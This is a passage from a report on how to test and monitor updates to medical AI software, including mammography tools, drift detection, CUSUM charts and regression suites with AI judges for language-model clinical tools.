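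In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample. They ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara on 117,709 past examinations from two centres in Norway's national programme, where the women's later diagnoses were on record. Radiologists had found 737 cancers at screening, and another 200 were interval cancers, found between screening rounds, usually within two years of a normal result. The area under the curve for both kinds of cancer together rose from 0.908 to 0.928 with the newer version.

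Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk. Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 10.1% of examinations and version 2.1 to 10.7%, so the update did not shift the scale much.

| Who gave the cancer the top score | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 631 | 66 |
| Version 2.1 only | 58 | 23 |
| Version 1.7 only | 11 | 24 |
| Neither version | 37 | 87 |

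For cancers found at screening, a split of 58 to 11 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without pairing, the study would have needed two separate groups of women and nearly twice as many cancers to measure the difference as precisely. For interval cancers, the split of 23 to 24 is almost exactly even.

Interval cancers matter more to a payer, because radiologists had already found the other 737 cancers without any software. The 47 extra top scores mean that the software agreed with the radiologists more often, but they do not show that a programme would find more cancers than it does now. The closer agreement could help a programme that wants software to replace one of its two readers, since one radiologist had seen nothing suspicious in 23 of the 58 cancers that moved up to the top score.

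The new version also agreed more often with the radiologists' false alarms. Of 3,071 examinations after which radiologists had recalled women without cancer, version 1.7 gave the top score to 774 and version 2.1 to 963. The study used old examinations, so it doesn't show how many women radiologists would recall if they saw the new scores.

The cancers gained and lost differed by grade. Pathologists grade invasive tumours from 1 to 3, and grade 3 tumours tend to grow fastest. Across both kinds of cancer, version 2.1 gave the top score to 27 grade 1 tumours that version 1.7 had scored lower, and lost six. For grade 3 tumours, it gained 17 and lost 16. Nearly all the net gain was therefore in slower-growing tumours, some of which might never have harmed the woman. The counts are small, some tumours had no recorded grade, and Larsen and colleagues saw no clear pattern among the interval cancers.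 Still, a payer who asked only for the area under the curve would not have known to check the grades of the tumours gained and lost.

The best trial evidence for Transpara also concerns the older version. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, one radiologist read examinations that version 1.7 scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. This approach detected 29% more cancers at screening than standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues, who published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, found 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. Version 2.1 has been available since December 2024. Larsen and colleagues think it might detect even more cancers at screening, but a health service that buys it because of MASAI would be relying on a trial of a different version.

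Repeating a trial for every release would be impractical. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a design that reuses data from the trial of an earlier version and calculates how many new patients are still needed to test the update. Reused data can mislead if patients or care have changed since the first trial.

### Small losses that add up

Many tests of an update allow a non-inferiority margin, and the total loss this permits depends on which version is the reference. If the tester compares each version with the one before, a margin of d permits a total loss of k × d after k updates. A product with a sensitivity of 85% and a margin of two points could fall to 75% after five updates without failing a test. If the tester compares every version with the original instead, each version needs a sensitivity of at least 83% to pass, however many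 updates there are.

A version that is worse by the full margin will seldom pass, because the tester has to allow for chance, but versions with smaller losses pass more easily. Suppose the margin is five points, the measured difference has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval must stay within the margin. A version then passes if its measured loss is below about two points (5 − 1.96 × 1.5 = 2.06), so one that is truly two points worse would pass about half the time. If a company submitted ten updates in a row, each two points worse than the version then in use, about five would pass and the product would end up about ten points worse.

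When each new version is compared only with the last approved one, small losses can add up, which drug researchers call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, using a non-inferiority margin of five percentage points. Each proposed version lost 2.5 points on either sensitivity or specificity and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. On average over 50 runs, comparing each version only with the latest approved one let sensitivity fall from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. Comparing each version with the original kept both at about 78%.

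But comparing only with the original can lose later gains. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved at first, then alternately got worse and better. The original had a sensitivity of 69.7%. Sensitivity ended at 80.1% when new versions were compared with the latest version, and at 74.9% when they were compared with the original. In the second case, a version that had lost several points still passed because it was better than the original. Feng and colleagues therefore tried a rule that each version must be acceptable against every version approved so far. This rule prevented most of the loss in the first simulation and kept the gains in the second.

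The FDA's comparison of a new version with both the original device and the latest version partly meets this rule. It protects patients less when the margin is wide, as with Fibresolve's ten points. It also may not protect a payer, which should compare new versions with the one it assessed. If an insurer agreed a price after the third release, when sensitivity had risen from 70% to 80%, a later version could lose most of that gain and still pass a test against the original, while the price stayed the same.

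The strict rule can also delay good updates, and it assumes that the patient population stays much the same. When Feng and colleagues simulated a population that changed so much that which version was better kept changing, sensitivity under the rule ended at 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original version left alone. They suggest that experts could do a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic tests in between. These analyses could coincide with an HTA body's own reassessments.

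### How a test set wears out

A test set loses value each time a developer learns from it. Suppose an update fails, and the company adjusts the model and tests it again on the same cases. After enough attempts, the model may pass because it has adapted to those cases, even if no one meant to cheat.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of whom work for the FDA, simulated a developer who tried to exploit the test results. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases, and each test had a 10% chance of wrongly passing a version. With no correction for repeated testing, the developer got at least one inferior version approved in 75% of runs. The area under the curve appeared to have risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen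 by 0.025.

Feng and colleagues propose telling the developer only whether each version passed, and making the pass mark stricter to allow for the number of attempts. The developer can respond differently to a pass and a fail, so 15 tests create a tree of 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, possible versions. The simplest correction divides the 10% tolerance for error among all of them, which makes each test so strict that many good updates fail. Feng and colleagues instead transfer a successful version's share of the tolerance to later tests, and take account of how similar the versions are. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly beneficial updates, the simple correction approved two updates on average and their best method approved 5.5. The final area under the curve was 0.75 with the simple correction and 0.80 with their best method.

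The same problem can arise before an update leaves the company. A developer who reports the highest score among many candidates will tend to overstate the gain, because that score is partly due to luck. Sunaryono measured this on several collections of prediction tasks and found that between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates that looked better on the data used to choose them were no better on fresh data. Among updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less, 38% to 64% were no better. Among those with an apparent gain above two points, at most 4% were no better.

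On 12 medical tasks, a stricter rule reduced the share of false improvements from 20% to zero. The rule selects the update using two thirds of the data, tests it on the remaining third, and repeats this with each third held out in turn. It accepts the update only if the gain is still above a minimum after allowing for chance. These were standard prediction models, not commercial devices, so the rates may differ for products on sale. Still, a payer should give little weight to a vendor's claim of a half-point gain unless the vendor measured it on cases not used to choose the update.

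### Who should hold the test set

Manufacturers currently hold most of the test data. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change control plans calls for sequestered test data, meaning data that developers cannot access. If the data stay within the company, though, a payer cannot easily check how many versions failed before one passed.

A screening programme or a group of hospitals would be better suited to hold the test set, since it has the images, learns the diagnoses and bears the consequences of the results. It could run the vendor's software on its own computers, log every attempt, and tell the vendor only whether the software passed. The payer should see the full counts, including which kinds of patient gained and lost, because it does not tune the model. PERFORMS shows that a national programme can maintain test sets for years.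 An HTA body such as NICE holds few images, but it could make its guidance depend on the result.

*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a product that testers ran on a calibration set again after updates in the ninth and fifteenth months of monitoring. Its accuracy improved slightly each time. The updates also added new kinds of finding, such as fibrocystic changes and skin thickening. A test set can measure a new function only if its cases are labelled for that function, so whoever holds the set would have to add labels whenever the product takes on a new task.

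The holder also has to keep the cases current. A fixed set gradually stops resembling today's patients and scanners, while a new set makes results hard to compare with earlier ones. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, all FDA scientists, separate the effect of a new model from the effect of a new test set. Suppose the old version scores 0.6 on the old cases and the new version scores 0.8 on the new cases. The tester also runs the old version on the new cases. If it scores 0.8 there too, the new cases are easier and the model has not improved. If it scores 0.6, the whole gain comes from the model. The vendor has to keep the old version available for this test.

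They also test the new version on older cases, giving less weight to the oldest. This can reveal a model that has adapted to new patients but become worse for earlier ones. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that a model retrained on data from new sites became significantly worse at the original site. If those earlier patients still attend, their cases should stay in the test set.

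A national dataset cannot replace local data, because the best threshold varies with the equipment and the patients. Local data need to include some people whom the software did not flag. A tuberculosis programme that tests only flagged people cannot count the cases the software misses, so Chen and colleagues recommend testing everyone during validation or adding a random sample of people who were not flagged. In breast screening, an interval cancer can appear up to two years after a normal result, so the newest examinations with complete outcomes are already about two years old.

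## Monitoring performance in routine use

A paired test compares two versions of the software on stored cases, so it can't show what happens when a hospital replaces a scanner a month later. Someone also has to monitor the product in use, and can track its inputs (the images or patient data that reach the software), outputs (its scores and flags) and outcomes (whether its answers were right).

| What the team watches | Data needed | Typical delay | What it misses |
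|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Images or patient records, with details such as the scanner's software version | Hours to days | Whether accuracy has changed, and changes in how the inputs relate to disease |
| Outputs | Scores and flags, with the date, site and machine | Days to weeks | Errors that leave the number of flags about the same |
| Outcomes | Confirmed diagnoses, including for some people the software did not flag | Weeks to years | Small losses, until enough cases build up |

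A review found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA (cited in Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*).

### Watching the inputs

Input monitoring compares recent images or patient records with those from a reference period. It doesn't require diagnoses, so it can raise an alarm quickly. For patient records, a hospital can chart the average of each variable and the share of missing values. Images contain too many pixels to chart individually, so software first condenses each image into a short list of numbers. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes this approach.

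Clalit, an Israeli health fund, uses a model to identify patients who are likely to need hospital care, so that nurses can contact them first. It monitors the model's inputs, and in mid-2023 it detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) notes that the same change in a more influential variable could have affected the final score, which suggests that this shift did little harm.

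An input alarm doesn't show whether accuracy has risen or fallen. *The impact of updated imaging software* (Cai, Golatta and colleagues, 2025) compared the old and new versions of the software for an ultrasound technique that measures how stiff a breast lump is. In 385 patients measured with both versions, the average reading was about 3 metres per second with the old software and about 5 with the new. The study then tested three models trained on readings from the old software. An input monitor would have raised the same alarm for all three, but with the new readings the area under the curve rose from 0.90 to 0.94 for one model and from 0.87 to 0.93 for another, and fell from 0.89 to 0.85 for the third.

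Like the drift score in AEGIS, an input monitor misses concept drift, meaning changes in the disease itself or in how doctors diagnose it. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated such a failure, in which the share of correct flags fell but statistical tests on the most important inputs found no change.

### Watching the outputs

Output monitoring needs only a log of scores and flags, and a study in Aberdeen shows how much such a log can reveal. Researchers ran Mia, the breast screening product that needed 16,204 examinations to set its threshold, on past mammograms from 55,916 women who attended an NHS programme in north-east Scotland between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia's results did not affect the women's care.

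At the threshold the vendor had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test group for further examination, compared with 5.4% for the first human reader. Mia's area under the curve was 0.95, so it ranked the women well and the problem was mainly the threshold.

The team then tried a threshold set for the site and plotted Mia's monthly recall rate. The rate jumped on four of the five X-ray machines, at a different date for each, and the dates matched an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed. Its monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% on the old software and between 23.8% and 38.6% on the new, roughly a threefold rise. The human reader's rate stayed in much the same range, which suggests that the women being screened had not changed either.

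The vendor then set one threshold for each version of the equipment software, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new. With these thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women in the test group and found 91.4% of the cancers that the programme had found. That recall rate is still more than twice the first reader's. The study covered one product in one region, but it shows that an update to another supplier's software can suddenly change the output of a locked algorithm.

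Output monitoring would have revealed the jump within days. The programme screened about 18,600 women a year, nearly all on four machines, or about 18 women per machine each working day. If one machine's flag rate tripled from 10% to 30%, the team would need about 25 examinations for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The machine would reach that number on its second day. If the team pooled all four machines, the first upgrade would raise the overall rate only from 10% to 15%, and the team would need about 250 examinations, which would take most of a week. The image files also recorded the equipment's software version, so a list of the versions in use would have shown the upgrade on the day it happened.

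Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used output monitoring this way in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Several of them work for Google, whose mammography software they ran silently on 9,266 women at 12 London sites, with thresholds set on older data. After about two weeks, the software was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team wanted the software to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, so it reset the thresholds. The software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the readers recalled 4.7% at both services, so only one service met the target.

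The human readers had become more specific since the older data were collected, and some sites had newer X-ray machines. In the team's retrospective data, the software recalled 10.9% of women on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% on an older one. The recall rate also varied so much from week to week that Kelly and colleagues warn that drift is hard to detect. That variation may hide a rise from 6% to 7%, though a tripled rate stands out.

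A vendor can monitor the distribution of all its software's scores, not just the cases it flags. Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, did this for 36,581 records from four US centres that used mammography software from their employer, Therapixel. Each centre's scores correlated with the expected pattern at between 0.975 and 0.998. The software appeared to be working normally throughout, so the study doesn't show how far the correlation would fall if it malfunctioned.

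The main weakness of output monitoring is that missed cancers hardly affect the number of flags. In a group of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, a product with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 1,048. If its sensitivity falls to 85%, it misses three more cancers and flags 1,045 women, a change too small for any chart to detect. Similarly, the update to Transpara hardly changed the share of examinations with the top score, although it changed which tumours got that score.

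### Watching the outcomes

Confirmed diagnoses are the only direct evidence of accuracy, but they come slowly and in small numbers. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of confirmed cases it needs is

n = ((1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 250

The figures 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. If 0.6% of the people screened have the disease, 250 cases means screening about 42,000 people. At 20,000 people a year, that would take just over two years, plus the time it takes to discover missed cases. A tripled flag rate can be detected in fewer than 100 examinations because every examination counts towards the flag rate, whereas only examinations of people with the disease count towards sensitivity.

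The wait also depends on what counts as a case. Kelly and colleagues followed 115,973 women for 39 months. Google's software had a sensitivity of 91% for cancers found at the original screening. When they also counted cancers that appeared later, including those found at the next screening round, its sensitivity was 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader. A payer that compared this year's figure, based only on cancers found at screening, with an earlier one based on full follow-up would see a large apparent improvement even if the software had not improved.

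Teams can check performance sooner by using a substitute for the final outcome. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, Feng and colleagues suggest checking how well it predicts five-day survival, because a false alarm does little harm if it only prompts someone to investigate. In radiology, a language model can extract diagnoses from written reports and compare them with the software's answers. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review that describes this approach, warns that the extracted diagnoses contain errors.

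Another option is to ask clinicians whether they agree with each result. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports 638 ratings in 13 weeks, covering only 14.9% of the reports the software returned. Of these ratings, 78.1% were positive. Clinicians may be more likely to rate answers that annoy or impress them, so 78.1% is not an estimate of accuracy. Ratings of flagged cases also won't reveal what the software missed. Finding missed cases again requires a random sample of unflagged ones.

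### A chart that adds up the misses

If a team repeats a test every month with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%, assuming the tests are independent. A fixed trigger, such as a fall of five percentage points, does not account for chance variation. In *ReclAIm*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2025) tested an automated monitor that retrained a model if any accuracy measure fell by more than 5%. It retrained 8 of 18 models. For six of those eight, the new data were a random part of the original dataset, so there had been no drift in patients or scanners.

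The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which dates from 1954 and is already common in monitoring surgery, deals with repeated checks by adding up the evidence as it arrives. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, set out the version for yes-or-no results. Applied to missed cancers, the chart starts at zero and moves each time a cancer is confirmed:

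Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

Here Cₜ is the chart's value after cancer number t, and Wₜ is a weight that depends on whether the software flagged that cancer. The team chooses two miss rates in advance, the acceptable rate c₀ and the smallest unacceptable rate c₁. The weights are

- W = ln(c₁ ÷ c₀) if the software missed the cancer;
- W = ln((1 − c₁) ÷ (1 − c₀)) if the software flagged it.

For a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, c₀ is 0.10 and c₁ is 0.15. Each miss adds 0.405 to the chart and each detected cancer subtracts 0.057, so about seven detections cancel out one miss. The chart never falls below zero, which stops a long run of good results from hiding a later decline. When the value passes a limit h, the team investigates. With h = 2.5, ten misses among 35 cancers would trigger an investigation.

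The limit determines the false-alarm rate. The figures below come from a standard approximation, and the times assume a programme that confirms 120 cancers a year.

| Limit h | Average wait for a false alarm if sensitivity stays at 90% | Average wait for an alarm if sensitivity falls to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | About 950 cancers (8 years) | About 140 cancers (14 months) |
| 4 | About 5,300 cancers (44 years) | About 260 cancers (26 months) |

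With a limit of 4, the chance of a false alarm within 260 cancers is about 5%, so the chart performs much like the single test on 250 cases. Unlike that test, the chart doesn't require anyone to choose a test date, and it responds sooner to a worse failure. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the alarm would come after about 50 cancers. With a limit of 2.5, the team would learn of the smaller decline a year earlier, but the chance of a false alarm would be roughly 12% each year. That may be acceptable for a screening programme that can investigate alarms cheaply.

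*Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) reports that the chart is optimal when the team has correctly specified the situation before and after the change, and loses some of its power otherwise. A team that doesn't trust an approximation can instead set the limit to the natural logarithm of A, which guarantees an average wait of at least A cases before a false alarm. *E-detectors* (2022) cautions that this choice can be very conservative. For an average wait of at least 5,000 cancers, the limit would be 8.5, and the fall to 85% would take more than twice as long to detect as with a limit of 4.

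Hubig and colleagues set the limit by simulation. They generate many sequences of results for a hospital whose performance has not changed, record the highest value the chart reaches in each, and choose the limit that only 5% of the sequences exceed. They tested this on measures of hospital quality in Bavaria. At a hospital with 105 patients a year and a usual failure rate of 19%, the chart detected a tripling of the odds of failure within the year in 99% of simulations. In most of the other scenarios, it had a low chance of detecting a decline, and at hospitals with seven patients a year it usually gave no alarm. A single clinic that uses an AI product for a rare disease would have the same difficulty, which is a reason to pool results across sites.

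### When the tool changes the outcome

Outcome data can mislead when a tool prompts treatment, because the tool appears to get worse as it prevents more cases. Suppose software predicts that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of sepsis, and about 40 would develop it without treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts with early antibiotics, and only 20 patients develop sepsis. The software now appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two, so an outcome monitor would flag the software even though its alerts prevented about 20 cases.

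The opposite error is more dangerous. If a tool predicts that a patient will not survive and doctors withdraw intensive care because of it, the patient's death appears to confirm the prediction. A payer would see stable accuracy while the tool was causing harm.

Judging the software only on untreated patients can give misleading results, because these are mostly the patients it scored as low risk, and the group changes as doctors come to trust the software more or less. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this change can increase the rate of false alarms in monitoring. It proposes comparing untreated patients who have the same predicted risk, for example by checking whether about 20% of those with a predicted risk of 20% still develop the condition.

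That comparison is valid if the recorded information accounts for the doctors' choice of whom to treat. It is also valid if doctors rely on unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. The measured risk would then be wrong by the same amount every month, and a change would still show. Neither condition is easy to check from the monitoring data. The method also needs some untreated patients at every level of risk, so if doctors treated everyone with a high score, it could not detect a failure among those patients.

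The team tried the method on a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The locked version set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version the team kept retraining stayed accurate.

Statistically, the best solution is to withhold the software's predictions for a random group of patients and compare the results. Feng, Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that this is ethically difficult once doctors believe the tool helps. A health service that introduces a product one hospital at a time temporarily has a comparison group without taking the tool away from anyone, though the hospitals may differ in other ways. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a test of whether predictions are changing outcomes. A team could repeat it periodically and use the more complicated corrections only where necessary.

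The feedback is weaker for software that reads images, because flagging a tumour doesn't create or remove it. But the software can still influence the doctor whose opinion serves as the correct answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced mammogram readers. If a team takes its labels from reports by radiologists who had seen the software's result, the software's agreement with those labels will overstate its accuracy. Reviewers who check a sample of cases should therefore not see the software's result.

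### Drift in one group of patients

An average can hide a serious decline in a small group. Suppose 10% of the people with a disease belong to one ethnic group, and the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% for them but stays at 90% for everyone else. Overall sensitivity falls only to 88%, and a team monitoring only that figure would need about 1,470 confirmed cases to detect the change. A team monitoring the group separately could detect it with about 25 of the group's cases, which would turn up among the first 250 or so overall.

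Monitoring each group on a separate chart increases the chance of a false alarm. With 20 groups and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *KAISEN* (2026) measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed changes, using a CUSUM monitor for differences between groups on simulated changes across 16 diseases. With the lowest alarm limit, the monitor detected the change in 41 of 48 runs but gave at least one false alarm in 11. Doubling the limit reduced detections to 38 and runs with a false alarm to 3. The higher limit therefore reduced detection only slightly in this test, although a smaller or more gradual change would be harder to detect.

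Small groups are hard to monitor even with separate charts. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their prospective study lasted about two months at two screening services, which was too short for firm conclusions about fairness. In their retrospective data, only 21 of the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity had cancer. NHS records of ethnicity were also incomplete, and a group can't be monitored without knowing who belongs to it. Technical groups, such as women screened on a particular machine, are easier to monitor because the image files usually include the machine's name.

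### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

Because diagnoses are slow to arrive, researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the inputs and outputs alone. One method averages the probabilities the software assigns to its answers to estimate the share that are correct. This fails if the probabilities are unreliable at a new hospital, and *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) notes that imaging models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

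Another method reweights old cases with known answers to resemble current patients. Suppose sensitivity was 90% in younger patients and 80% in older ones, with equal numbers of cases in each group. If 70% of cases now occur in older patients, the estimate falls from 85% to 83%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that the relationship between inputs and disease has not changed. The estimate would stay at 83% even if a new variant of the disease had made the software much worse in both groups.

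More data would not remove this weakness. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that two kinds of change can produce identical new inputs but different accuracy. Without diagnoses, a team must assume which kind of change has happened, and a method that estimates accuracy correctly for one will get it wrong for the other.

Recent tests suggest that these estimates work best for changes in equipment. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulated images from a different scanner or type of patient and measured how much accuracy changed. For chest X-rays, the correlation between the predicted and real changes was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best older method. Changes in patient demographics had smaller, more variable effects that were harder to predict. The method scored only 0.49 on a measure of whether it ranked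 the changes correctly, so it may separate large losses from small ones better than it ranks similar ones. A hospital could use a simulation like this before replacing a scanner, to decide how closely to monitor the software afterwards.

*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models by their predicted performance at a new hospital, without using any diagnoses from that hospital. In the best case, the rank correlation with true performance was 0.943, meaning that only one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. Such a ranking could help a buyer choose between products, but a payer would still not know whether the best one had a sensitivity of 90% or 75%.

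A model's confidence can also be a better warning of falling accuracy than a change in its inputs. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a model that reads tissue images and found that changes in the images did not always reduce accuracy. An index based on the model's confidence tracked the drops in accuracy more closely.

Estimates like these can help a team decide when to ask experts for diagnoses. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct declining performance, describes a method that can request expert diagnoses when its estimate is uncertain. Experts would then spend their time on the periods and sites where something seems to have changed. The team would still need diagnoses for a random sample of ordinary cases, because the estimate can stay the same while the disease changes.

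## Tools built on language models

The tests and charts in the last two sections mostly rely on a score or flag that a later diagnosis can confirm. A tool built on a language model writes text, such as a summary of a patient's records, a draft letter or an answer to a doctor's question, and no laboratory result will show whether that text is right. The tool may also word its answer differently each time it reads the same records, so if two versions answer one case differently, the update may not be the cause. Teams usually can't chart a flag rate either, as they could have done to spot the X-ray upgrade in Aberdeen.

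### A product in layers

A language-model product has several layers, and a change to any of them can alter its output. The table shows the layers of a hypothetical tool that summarises hospital records and answers clinicians' questions about them.

| Layer | What it does | Example of a change | Who might make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Generates the text | A newer release replaces the old one | The model's developer |
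| Instructions | Tell the model what to write | A new limit of 200 words per summary | The vendor |
| Retrieved documents | Supply records and guidelines | A new antibiotic policy | The hospital |
| Settings | Control how much the model reads and how much its wording varies | A shorter extract from each record, to cut costs | The vendor |
| Safety filters | Block risky answers | A stricter filter on questions about overdoses | The vendor or the developer |
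| Interface | Shows the text and collects edits | An "accept all" button | The vendor or the hospital |

Even a stylistic change to the instructions, such as a 200-word limit, may cause a summary to omit the patient's penicillin allergy. The effect of the instructions also depends on the model, so a new model might follow the old instructions more literally and leave out details that its predecessor included.

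The vendor may not control the underlying model. The FDA notes in a summary for its advisory committee that these models may not be medical devices themselves but "are intended to change rapidly over time".

### NHS Safe Summarisation

NHS Safe Summarisation, one of the three test cases at the MHRA's February 2026 workshop, uses a language model to turn the notes in a patient's electronic record into a structured summary for clinicians. The MHRA's record of the discussion covers what would count as a significant change, how to validate text that varies, whether clinicians keep checking that text, and how to go back to an earlier version.

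Participants ranked changes partly by which part of the tool they affected. They thought that rewording the instructions or slightly adjusting the workflow was probably low risk, and that a change control plan could cover it if the manufacturer documented the change and performance stayed within set limits. Adding trusted documents might improve the summaries but would still need a structured evaluation. They considered switching to a different version of the underlying model riskier, and thought that in most cases a plan could not cover it.

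That last view would be awkward for a vendor that rents its model, because the vendor might need a new regulatory review each time the developer retired a release, on a timetable the vendor didn't set. Participants also warned that the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its effect, which depends on how the change interacts with the rest of the system. A payer could automatically reassess a tool when its underlying model is replaced, but it shouldn't assume that new instructions are harmless.

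Variable output also undermines regression testing, the usual way of checking software after an update, in which engineers rerun old inputs and confirm that the outputs match. A summariser can produce two different summaries that are both good. Participants wanted manufacturers to treat variation as part of the design and to measure the errors that matter for the task. For summaries, these include invented content, missing clinical information and misplaced emphasis.

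In NHS Safe Summarisation, clinicians can edit each summary, add information and rate its quality. Participants doubted that this review would remain a reliable safeguard, because people check less carefully as they grow used to a tool. Suppose four summaries in every 100 omit something important. If clinicians at first notice three of the four but later notice only two, the number they miss doubles, although the software hasn't changed.

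Participants attributed over-reliance to the system, the clinical setting and the pressure of work rather than to careless individuals, and said manufacturers were responsible for designing systems that support real review. Shorter review times and fewer ratings could be warning signs of over-reliance, but neither is conclusive, since clinicians might also spend less time on summaries that have become clearer.

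A team that needs to undo an update could return to the previous model, switch to another AI version or stop using AI. Participants thought a change control plan should define what would trigger such a move, how the manufacturer numbers and retires versions, and how users will hear about the move. If a safety problem prompted it, the manufacturer should also include the problem in post-market surveillance. Stopping may be unrealistic once staffing and routines have adapted to the tool. A team can return to an earlier model only while its developer keeps it running, so a buyer should find out how long that will be.

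### A regression suite for behaviour

An assessor can adapt regression testing by checking how the tool behaves instead of whether its wording stays the same. Clinicians write down what a good answer must and must not contain for, say, 100 sets of records. Each version then answers every case several times, with the instructions, documents, settings and filters the hospital will use. For the hypothetical tool above, the suite might include these cases.

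| Behaviour | Case | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | An old letter mentions a penicillin allergy | The summary leaves it out |
| Invented content | The records contain no smoking history | The summary describes a non-smoker |
| Unsafe advice | A doctor asks for a drug dose for a patient with kidney failure | The tool gives the standard dose without a warning |
| Refusal | The records describe a past overdose | The tool declines to summarise them |
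| Handling of uncertainty | Two letters give different diagnoses | The summary presents one as settled |

To detect capability drift, the test suite should also include tasks the product isn't meant to perform, such as questions about drug doses for a tool that drafts letters.

Running each case more times makes the suite more likely to find intermittent errors. If a version makes an error on a case with probability p each time, the chance of seeing the error at least once in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An error that occurs one time in ten has a 10% chance of appearing in a single run, a 41% chance in five runs and a 95% chance in 29 runs. An assessor could run the most dangerous cases about 30 times and the others five times.

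Repeated runs don't replace a wide range of cases. Suppose the old version fails in 20 of 500 runs (100 cases, five runs each) and the new one fails in 40. If all 500 runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 tests. But the 20 extra failures might come from just four cases that the new version now gets wrong every time. The assessor would know that the new version fails on those four, but all four would favor the same version by chance one time in eight, so they are weak evidence about other patients.

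A version of a tool that gives no unsafe advice on 300 separate cases could still have a true rate of unsafe advice as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* mentions a vendor whose system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. At that scale, a 1% error rate would mean more than 10,000 faulty notes a week.

### Checking the graders

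Running two versions of a tool five times on each of 100 cases produces 1,000 answers to grade. A program can grade some of them by a fixed rule, such as checking that a dose calculation is correct. For the rest, vendors and researchers increasingly use a second language model, called an AI judge, to grade each answer against written criteria.

To check the judge, several clinicians apply the same criteria to a sample of the same answers, without seeing the judge's grades or one another's. The assessor then counts how many of the answers that the clinicians failed were also failed by the judge. Overall agreement can be high even when the judge misses every unsafe answer. Suppose the clinicians and the judge agree on 90 of 100 notes, and the other 10 are five unsafe notes that the judge passed and five safe ones that it failed. If the clinicians found 50 unsafe notes, the judge caught 45 of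 them, or 90%, but if they found only five, it caught none.

Real AI judges can be this lenient. In a study of a decision-support system for children's care, cited in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, AI judges passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Judges also miss omissions. Across eight judge designs, they could tell a complete note from the same note with a fact removed only slightly more often than chance. Detection partly recovered when the judge checked each fact in the conversation against the note. A regression suite makes this check easier because its cases are fixed, so clinicians need to list the required facts only once.

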